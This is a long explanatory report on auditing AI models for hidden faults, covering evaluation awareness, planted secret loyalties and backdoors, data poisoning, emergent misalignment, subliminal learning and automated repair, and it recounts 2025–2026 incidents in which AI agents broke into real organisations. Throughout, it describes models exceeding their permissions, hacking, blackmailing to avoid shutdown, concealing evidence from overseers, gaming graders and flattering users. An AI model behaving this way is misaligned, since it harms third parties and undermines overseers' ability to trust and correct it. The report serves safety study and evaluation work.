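Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also re-examined the model with a hidden objective from the 2025 auditing game, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that tries to do whatever it believes reward models will score highly. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 audited the model and won if it established that the model knew its odd habits exploited known errors in reward models. Without access to the training data, the agent won 12% to 15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% without one, even when it had other tools for analysing the model's internals. In a typical win, the agent asked the model for a recipe, noticed that it included unnecessary chocolate, and found a description that linked the chocolate to known biases of reward models.

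The researchers trained this autoencoder only on general text, but both of its parts started as copies of the misaligned model, which had learned its objective partly from invented documents. The verbaliser may have been repeating content from those documents, much as the document-trained models in *AuditBench* did. Auditors will seldom have that advantage with a real fault. The researchers also changed the scoring rules to give more credit for evidence from internals, because they thought the earlier rules had undervalued it.

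The result also depended on which layer the autoencoder was trained on. One trained on a later layer produced descriptions of individual biases but not of the objective behind them. When the agent could search the original pretraining data, it found the invented documents almost immediately, and the autoencoder didn't help. The autoencoder is most useful when auditors can't find the cause in the data, but even then the agent failed at least 85% of the time.

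### Removing awareness to see what changes

Even accurately detecting that a model is aware of being tested doesn't show that this awareness affects its behaviour, so researchers can suppress the awareness and repeat the test. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers compared a prompt stating that the model was being tested with a matching ordinary prompt to find a pattern in the model's activations, then subtracted that pattern at every layer during a test. They kept the change to about a tenth of the usual size of an activation, because larger changes can make a model incoherent. If the model misbehaves more after the subtraction, its awareness of being tested, or something closely related, was probably reducing its misbehaviour.

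Claude Sonnet 4.5, an early case, said it was being tested or refused to continue about 13% of the time, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. Suppressing the internal patterns related to this awareness made the model mention it much less and misbehave more in some tests, with one misbehaviour rate rising from 0% to about 8%. The altered model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over them.

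Anthropic suspected that recognising a test makes a model pay more attention to its ethical principles. That explanation would be reassuring about the model's intentions, but the test results would be just as misleading, because the model would still behave worse when it didn't recognise a test.

The effect also varies with the kind of misbehaviour. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that suppressing awareness made the model cooperate more with misuse and harmful instructions but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. People worried about hidden aims most want to measure those last three behaviours.

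The model may also have cooperated more with misuse because subtracting a pattern for "this is a test" removed some of its ability to notice suspicious requests. A manipulative user and a tester imitating one look much alike. In one conversation about an illegal online marketplace, the autoencoder's description mentioned an "adversarial safety evaluation", while the model refused for what the summary calls genuine ethical reasons. Researchers could check this explanation by subtracting the same pattern when the model receives real harmful requests. If it became more compliant there too, the pattern would represent more than the presence of a test.

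Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made a more precise change in a toy experiment. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a system prompt that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then took the description of one activation, changed "reward" to "penalty", and had the reconstructor turn both versions back into activations. They added the difference to the model's activations at that one token:

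new activation = old activation + strength × (rebuilt from edited text − rebuilt from original text),

with the difference rescaled to a chosen size. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than when the researchers added a random pattern. This is good evidence that the model's unstated information about the reward was influencing its answer. The behaviour itself was fragile, however. It changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

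### Measurements from 2026

According to recent system cards, newer models are more aware of being tested. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, redo the last step of 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra for deception and sabotage in six invented settings. Both counted the cases in which a model stated in its chain of thought that it was being tested.

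| Setting | Model | Stated awareness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original coding traffic | Several OpenAI models | 0.76% |
| OpenAI's simulated coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| OpenAI's simulated coding tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |

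Transformer points out that Astra writes down less of its reasoning than its predecessors, so its true awareness may be higher still.

In OpenAI's simulation, Astra did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in 34 tasks, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. The reduction was about 57% when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had stated awareness of being tested. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but Astra could still have behaved better because it recognised the test without stating so.

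In Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a research task, or 0.17%. Its rate when unaware of being tested depends on how many runs it recognised as tests. If it recognised half of the 10,000 runs and behaved well in all of those, its rate in the rest would be 0.17% / 0.5 = 0.34%. If it recognised 99% of them, the rate would be 17%. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

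Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked outside targets, for example by trying to slip malicious code into a public software project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly judges that a setting is simulated, the test exaggerates the danger. However, models from other developers have mistaken real settings for simulated ones.

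According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports hidden awareness of grading in about 24% of training episodes on coding tasks where the risk of gaming the grader was high. In 6%, the model actively exploited this awareness. The model almost never stated that it was aware, and researchers could detect the awareness only with internal tools. It mainly affected how the model presented its work rather than the code itself, for instance by leading the model to stress its own transparency.

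OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some tests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and infers that future versions will always be aware of being tested unless OpenAI changes course. Two models are too few to establish that, but OpenAI had already said, when discussing GPT-6 Astra, that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond the chain of thought, and that it was looking into monitoring activations.

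### More realistic tests and records of real use

People who favour output testing can answer that when a model recognises a test, the fault lies in that particular test, and testers can fix it. Anthropic's older blackmail test belonged to a set with only three basic stories, told in many similar versions. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Anthropic said it would not report full results from this set for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often stated that it recognised the stories. Anthropic no longer trusted the model's behaviour in them to be representative.

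Deployment simulation starts from real conversations, so it doesn't need an invented story. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) reports that the method made models less likely to recognise a test and improved OpenAI's estimates of how they would behave after release. To check the realism of the coding version, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated with Astra, and asked which was real. The model chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the simulation were perfect.

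That is close, but Astra stated awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI puts more weight on the 42.6%, because the original traffic came from a mixture of models that may have been less aware than Astra. If Sol, at 2.8%, is typical of those models, the difference between models can explain only part of the gap. The rate of stated awareness in Astra's real traffic would be a better comparison, and OpenAI can measure it now that the model is in use.

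Records of real use avoid the problem of unconvincing tests, but a model may behave well there too because it expects to be watched. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, raised this concern in its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misalignment. If later models showed far less bad behaviour, METR would worry that they had learned to evade monitoring. It thinks ordinary pre-release testing cannot check for this, because doing so requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

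Realistic tests and internal readings can also support each other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote prompts to check the autoencoder, but testers could use the autoencoder to compare drafts of a test and keep the one that arouses less suspicion in the model. They would need to trust only the difference between the drafts, not every description. The combination is most useful for emergencies that have never happened, such as a model's chance to stop its own replacement. Developers have no records of real use to replay for these, so they have to invent the situation, and a model may behave well only because it doesn't believe the situation is real.

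## Finding failures in training data and reward signals

Training review avoids one of the main weaknesses of output testing, because a model that recognises a test can behave better in it but can't change the data it was already trained on. Unlike internal analysis, it also lets someone read a training example or check a grader without interpreting any activations. All three teams that won the 2025 auditing game with the hidden objective could search the training data, though that data described the fault in writing.

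### A secret loyalty that output tests missed

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tried both testing outputs and reading the training data on the same planted fault. Their models secretly favoured one politician. If a user held extreme views that would benefit the politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants.

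The researchers used five black-box methods, including direct questions and prefilling, and checked by hand every answer that an AI judge flagged. Auditors detected the secret loyalty in 0% of answers when they knew only that a model might have one, and again when they also knew what kind of conversation triggered it. A score of 0 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%, but every method gave that score on every model in both cases. Once the auditors knew which politician the model favoured, the best result was 5 out of 30 answers (17%), and many combinations of method and model stayed at 0%.

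The auditing program Petri did no better without the politician's name. Even auditors who knew both the politician and the trigger needed an ordinary model for comparison, because the smallest model not trained to be loyal still gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of its 20 conversations. Lamerton and Roger did not try tools that analyse a model's internals, but they think these might succeed where the black-box methods failed.

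Reading the training data worked much better. The researchers mixed the planted examples with ordinary conversations in three different proportions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 100 random transcripts from each mixture on a five-point scale of concern.

| Planted share of the data | Transcripts with the top rating | Planted ones among them |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
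| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

A difference of one transcript would change these percentages a lot. On average, the three samples would contain about 12, 6 and 3 planted examples, so the AI reader probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of them. But one clear example is enough to start an investigation. Dilution hid the fault more effectively from output tests than from the AI reader. The models trained on these mixtures still showed the loyalty in 56% to 65% of the conversations meant to bring it out, but auditors who knew the politician's name detected it in at most 1 of 30 answers.

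Only someone who holds the data can do this, so white-box access to the model is not enough. The task was also fairly easy because the planted examples included openly harmful advice.

### More data than anyone can read

Planted examples can be a far smaller share of the data than 3%. Lamerton and Roger cite research showing that about 250 planted documents in pretraining can give a backdoor to models of up to 13 billion parameters. Suppose a developer has 100 million documents, of which 250 are planted. A random document is then planted with probability

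p = 250 / 100,000,000 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁶.

A sample of 100 documents would have a 0.025% chance of including one. The developer would have to read about 1.2 million documents for a 95% chance of finding one, by the same 3/p rule that applies to rare failures in output tests. An AI reader could check all 100 million, but if it wrongly flagged one harmless document in 10,000, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms alongside at most 250 real ones.

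Developers can instead search the data for a particular subject. This is much faster, but it requires them to guess what the fault is, as output testers do.

### Narrow bad training can produce broad bad behaviour

Even a reviewer who finds bad examples may not foresee how they will affect the model. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security holes, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

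In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect in many other subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers about a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct answers about the same fields did not have this effect. Subtly wrong answers, which are harder to spot when checking data by eye, had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones.

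Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers also made models broadly misaligned. A score carries much less information than a written answer, so scores could hardly have taught a model many kinds of bad behaviour from scratch. The researchers suspected that the training was drawing on something the model had already learned.

To find out what that was, they trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations and compared how active its features were before and after the bad fine-tuning. From 2.1 million features they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, then strengthened or weakened each one to see how the model's behaviour changed. Ten had a strong effect. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was active on quotations from morally dubious characters in the pretraining text and on jailbreaks in which a user asks a model to play a character.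 Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better.

Training a model on bad car advice can also lead it to recommend crime. One proposed explanation is that the model learns many kinds of character during pretraining, including malicious ones. Malicious characters are more likely to give bad car advice, so the training strengthens them along with their other habits.

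Later work supports much of this account. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant pattern in a model before any bad fine-tuning, which is better evidence of a cause than finding it afterwards. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) worked backwards from such features to a million web documents from a pretraining set. The documents most closely connected with the features contained stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. Reviewers could use this internal analysis to choose which data to read, though a developer could hardly remove every such story from the training data.

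The bad character is only one cause of the misalignment. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that the bad training also weakens some features, and that strengthening certain of the weakened features realigns the model. Different bad datasets produced different mixtures of misbehaviour. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors.

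### An early warning from inside the model

OpenAI's researchers also mixed good and bad examples in different proportions. Their output test, which used 44 prompts, detected misalignment when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code examples were bad. The toxic persona feature was noticeably more active at 5% bad examples, when the output test score was still 0%.

This is one of the clearer cases in which an internal measurement gave a warning before an output test did. But the researchers had identified the feature by studying models they already knew were misaligned. They also compared each model with a copy from just before a short, narrow fine-tuning, and internal tools have generally done best in that situation. When they repeated the first step without the misalignment prompts, the toxic persona feature was still among the 100 features that had grown most. An auditor could read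 through 100 features, but would still have to work out which ones mattered. The feature being more active at 5% also doesn't show that the model would have harmed anyone.

The repair was surprisingly easy. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to lower the misaligned model's score to 0.1%, and a similar number of correct health answers lowered it to 0.5%. The researchers don't claim that other faults would be as easy to remove. They advise developers to check the data used near the end of training first, which also leaves less data to check.

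### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

Few developers would deliberately train a model on thousands of wrong answers, but faulty graders reward cheating by accident. In November 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that such cheating can lead to other serious misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a milder effect when they trained a model that cheated on real coding tasks. It scored 0% on their test for broad misalignment, but it deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often, and its toxic persona feature was more active.

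Before Anthropic trained Hacker-Opus on tasks with known loopholes, the model never carried out unauthorised attacks in simulated versions of recent break-ins. After the training, it took part in attacks in every simulation, and it gave advice on making biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. This comparison can't fully separate the effect of cheating from that of so much extra training, and the researchers call cheating a plausible but unproven cause of the real break-ins.

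These findings support the claim that one cause can produce many failures, and they are a good reason to check graders early. A loophole in a coding test looks like a minor engineering fault, so a developer who ranked faults by their direct harm would probably leave it until later. But reviewers learned that the loophole would lead to hacking or sabotage by training models and testing their behaviour, and they could not have learned this from the loophole alone.

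Reviewers can also read what a model writes while it is earning rewards. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, cites a finding that 72% of cheating episodes include an explicit justification in the chain of thought. These justifications would help a reviewer find many loopholes, though they often present the cheating as legitimate problem-solving. Rewards can also encourage bad behaviour without a loophole in any code. User ratings, for example, contributed to the excessive flattery that OpenAI had to correct in 2025. Anthropic has renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that reward misbehaviour, but it expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models advance.

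### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Reading the data can completely miss a harmful influence that isn't in the data's meaning. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues discovered such a case, which they called subliminal learning and described in *Nature* in April 2026. They told one model (the teacher) to love a particular animal, then had it continue sequences of random numbers. After discarding every answer that contained anything but numbers, they fine-tuned a second model (the student) on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's.

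Cloud and colleagues proved that if the student starts from the same weights as the teacher, a small enough training step on anything the teacher writes moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. Developers often train models on text that other models wrote, so a hidden fault might spread this way without any reviewer seeing it. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor and a tendency to hack can pass subliminally from one model to another, but only under particular conditions.

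Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that subliminal learning reliably spreads traits. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. In the models they studied, transfer was strongest when the addition was of medium size, and it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. Transfer also depended on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt from its training and in 13% without a system prompt, compared with 9% before any training. Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI's fine-tuning procedure is not public, so nobody outside the company can check whether LoRA explains those results.

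Deliberate tampering is a greater concern. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that a planted preference survived all 11 data-level defences they tested, but audits of the finished model sometimes revealed it.

Reward signals can carry traits too. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found that a model can pick up a preference from another model's scores during reinforcement learning, even though the scored text never mentions the preference. Cancelling the difference in scores between judges stopped the transfer. They detected no transfer when they built judges with the same preference from other data or on another model, so this effect is also fragile.

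One proposed defence examines changes in the weights instead of the data. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, have a suspect teacher produce several datasets about different tasks, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same base model on each. A hidden trait should change the weights in nearly the same way every time, while the skills for each task should change them by varying amounts. The method looks for the most consistent change by calculating

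S⁻¹ × (average change in the weights),

where S measures how much the changes vary between datasets.

Suppose four datasets move the weights by 0.9, 1.1, 1.1 and 0.9 in the direction of the trait, and by 2, 6, 10 and 14 in the direction of some skill. The averages are 1 and 8, so the skill dominates the average change. The variances are 0.01 and 20. The two sets of changes are uncorrelated, so multiplying by S⁻¹ divides each average by its variance, giving 1/0.01 = 100 for the trait and 8/20 = 0.4 for the skill.

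The researchers then exaggerate the resulting direction in the model and see what changes. In their experiments, the model started mentioning its favourite animal in answers about other subjects. Unlike most audits, the method doesn't require anyone to guess the trait beforehand. However, Egan and colleagues tested it only on animal preferences. It always produces a direction, even when there is no trait to find, and it could fail if the trait helps the model with its tasks. Someone still has to look at the altered model's outputs to find out what the direction means.

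### Repairing a gap in the training

Anthropic's work on blackmail is a well-documented attempt to trace a fault to its source in training. In a test that took place in a fictional company, Claude Opus 4 and other models had threatened an employee to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations: the safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the behaviour had spread from some other part of the training, or the safety training had failed to address it.

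Researchers concluded that Claude 4 misbehaved mostly because of a gap in its safety training, nearly all of which consisted of ordinary chats without tools. When the model acted alone with access to a company's email, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters, many of whom behave badly. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A reviewer searching the data for bad examples could have missed this cause, because the problem was a lack of good ones.

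The evidence against the other two explanations is less complete. In a smaller model, further reinforcement learning reduced the misbehaviour, which it shouldn't have done if the rewards were the cause. But the researchers used only environments meant to teach harmlessness, so the experiment provides little evidence about the environments that teach coding or other skills.

The first fix was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenes that resembled the tests and showed the assistant resisting the temptation to misbehave. Its average misbehaviour rate across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to 3%, and a larger set of these responses lowered it to about 1%. A very different dataset, in which users faced the dilemmas and the assistant advised them, worked just as well with one twenty-eighth of the text. In a separate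 experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Training on scenes that resembled the tests improved the test scores but not the model's results on a broader automatic audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in its training. The main effect of the training was to make the test a poor guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere. Training on the advice dataset produced better results on the broader audit, which is the main reason to think it changed more than the model's answers to familiar scenarios.

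All of these figures come from output tests. The researchers formed their explanation by thinking about the training data, but chose between repairs by counting how often each retrained model misbehaved. They acknowledge that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't try, and they don't claim that the repairs would prevent reward hacking.

### Automated repairs and the tests that judge them

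If an output test can judge a repair, AI agents can search for repairs by trial and error. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten faults in small models with public weights, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. They proposed training methods, ran them for about half an hour each, and received a score based on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

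(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 would therefore get 0.5. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't win by improving only the easiest one.

The best methods also reduced all ten faults on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and generally did so in conversations with Petri and on larger models. When agents tried to improve only one benchmark, the gains didn't carry over to others. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents achieved 85% of the possible improvement, compared with 20% for human researchers. The comparison favours the agents because the 28 researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

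Chen and colleagues report that, as a side effect, all ten repaired models became worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. The check on general ability did not catch these declines because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by rerunning the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the reported methods came from these attempts.

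In another experiment, an agent running on the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% for alignment in Petri's audit, close to the released version's 72%. The researchers rejected any repair that made the model more aware of being tested. Without that rule, the agent could have raised the score by teaching the model to recognise Petri.

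This approach can't start until somebody has found a fault and built a test for it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four more kinds of failure in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. An automated researcher working only from the older blackmail tests would have had no score showing that these other failures needed fixing.

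## How serious failures of 2025 and 2026 were discovered

Automated repair starts from a fault that somebody has already found, and most of the serious failures of 2025 and 2026 were ones that no developer had a test for. Users, victims, security staff and people searching old logs discovered them from what models had said or done. How far this supports output testing depends on what earlier tests had shown in each case and on how many other faults people caught before they caused incidents.

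### A flattering update that passed its tests

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Within days, users complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. It also encouraged impulsive decisions and reinforced people's anger and doubts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release.

OpenAI wrote on 2 May 2025 that the update had done well on its standard tests and that users in a small trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, so it had no scores to support the testers' doubts, and it released the update.

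OpenAI found the likely cause by reviewing the training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the reward signal that had limited flattery. A reviewer might have guessed beforehand that the new reward would favour flattery, but would have had to test the model to learn how much. The earliest warning came from people reading the model's outputs. The formal output tests gave no warning because they measured other things.

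### The break-in at Hugging Face

According to Willison's timeline, Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an AI agent had broken into some of its systems. The company didn't know which model was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agent took tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, and that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had carried out the break-in. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to test their hacking ability. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test.

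Output tests of GPT-5.6 Sol found a milder form of the same tendency. The model took objectionable actions in OpenAI's deployment simulation, and it cheated so much in outside tests that the testers couldn't measure its ability. A developer could have learned from these results that the model took shortcuts, but not that it would attack another company to find one.

The victim was the first to notice the incident, from its own records. According to OpenAI's technical report, the guardrails it uses in its products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe, so an automated monitor could have detected it if one had been running. It is still not fully clear why the agents behaved this way. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, are assessing the models' behaviour. METR has called for investigations of this kind to include running the models involved and analysing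 their training data.

### Four incidents in old test transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own past cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. A fourth was found in August.

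In each test, Claude had to retrieve hidden text from a fictional organisation's computers. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left a connection open.

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It did so in four separate runs, and in at least one it downloaded user data and deleted an account.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used what it obtained to enter a security company's database.
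- **An unreleased research model** broke into an unrelated organisation's systems, then stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into another organisation's machine in January 2026. Its task had become impossible, and a fault in the test software had kept it from giving up.

The original search missed the January incident because it left out a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission while assembling material for METR and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of them, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

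The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by late July hadn't noticed the intrusions. But the software repository's automatic security system removed the malicious package within an hour, and nobody there needed to know that an AI model had published it or why.

Earlier tests had found milder forms of this behaviour. Anthropic's system cards had described models that argued themselves into bad decisions or took reckless steps to finish a task. The company acknowledges that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment this severe. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that could not be solved within the permitted limits and that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of reality.

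### How Anthropic's explanation changed

On 30 July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model in a test. The prompt had said that Claude had no internet access, so Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for Claude to mistake real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped without being told to.

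By 31 August, Anthropic had blamed the models as well as its own security in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It said the models had shown motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. On 9 September, Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards calling the internet simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. The company also admitted that its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong, because they relied on what Claude said it believed.

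Experiments on the transcripts had prompted the change of view. The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, and the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly identified only about 1% as real. The comparison is somewhat unequal because nobody had asked the model during the incident whether the results were real. But the model had also described 72% of the results as part of the simulation, which the copies' answers contradict.

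The researchers also edited the transcript just before the model committed to publishing the package, then let the model continue. Strengthening the evidence that the internet was real raised the rate at which Mythos 5 acknowledged that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but had no significant effect on how often it went ahead. If an honest mistake had been the whole explanation, correcting it should have reduced the attacks. A blunt statement that the system was live on the public internet did stop the model from using its original route, although in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated alternative.

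Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. Evidence that the company was real barely changed how often it kept interacting with the target. A notice forbidding access cut the rate from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer instruction from the operator cut it to zero. Without these experiments, a developer might have tried to fix both models by teaching them to recognise the real internet, which Opus 4.7 could already do.

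A replay also made the encouraging result from July look weaker. When researchers restarted the research model from the point where it had stopped its attack, it stopped again within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. Anthropic thinks the original outcome may have been luck.

All of these findings came from outputs, but they required much more than ordinary black-box access. The researchers needed the original transcripts, the full chain of thought and the ability to restart a model partway through a task.

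### What re-running the scenarios showed

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the cybersecurity test. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The rate was 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models.

The 82% comes from a test in which an automated auditor was actively trying to bring out misbehaviour and the task had no solution within its stated limits, so it isn't the chance that Mythos 5 would repeat the original incident. Anthropic says a fixed test would probably give lower rates, and that it doesn't know how often such conditions arise in real use. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had also said that the environment, or the people in it, were fake. This time it was right, so the simulation can't establish how often the model would do the same to people it believed were real.

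Replays of the original transcripts resemble the incidents more closely. When replayed from the point where it had committed to publishing the package, Mythos 5 went ahead on the next turn about 77% of the time. Mythos 5.1 did so about 15% of the time, and Opus 5 never did. On the research model's transcript, however, Opus 5 went ahead almost every time. A replay also starts with another model's misbehaviour already in the transcript, which may encourage more of it.

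### What internal analysis and training review added

After behavioural experiments had pointed to biased reasoning, Anthropic also analysed Mythos 5's internals. The model explicitly called its surroundings simulated at 234 actions in the transcript. At 44 of these (19%), a natural-language autoencoder's description of its activations indicated that something was real, although the surrounding text expressed no doubt that the environment was simulated. A second tool found slightly more signs of words like "probably" and "perhaps" in sentences that called the environment simulated than in comparable text.

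The model may therefore have had doubts that it didn't write down. Anthropic calls this evidence weak because the autoencoder's descriptions can be false and some may only restate the text. For example, in several descriptions the model was building a justification for continuing, but it was writing out an argument at the time. Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and answers to follow-up questions more than these tools, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting that kind of evidence. Internal analysis supported the September explanation but wasn't needed to reach it.

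A review of training found no single root cause. Mild biased reasoning appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes for recent models, but did not become more common as training continued. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it on the grounds that a website was simulated. The websites were simulated, but Anthropic suspects that so much practice in simulations may bias its models towards assuming they are in one.

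The most useful finding concerned Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5. One version's training included tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, where only accepting failure earned a reward. The version trained without these tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, though the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic chose it because employees found it much more usable. The company now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake. When researchers resumed training from a midpoint with more tasks of this kind, the resulting model scored about 2.8 for biased reasoning, on a scale where 1 is best and 10 is worst, compared with about 4.1 for the final Mythos 5.

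The choice resembles the one OpenAI made with GPT-4o. People who tried the model liked it, and the company discounted a weak warning from its testing. Reviewers later found a contributing cause in the training, but they had to test the model's outputs to confirm that changing the training helped.

METR is investigating all four incidents independently. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts and to staff, who may share confidential information. This access lasts for an initial eight weeks, which both sides can extend. METR doesn't appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. The report on Anthropic that it published on 5 November is separate from this investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

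### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

On 28 July 2026, while Anthropic was still contacting victims, security staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving one of their test systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

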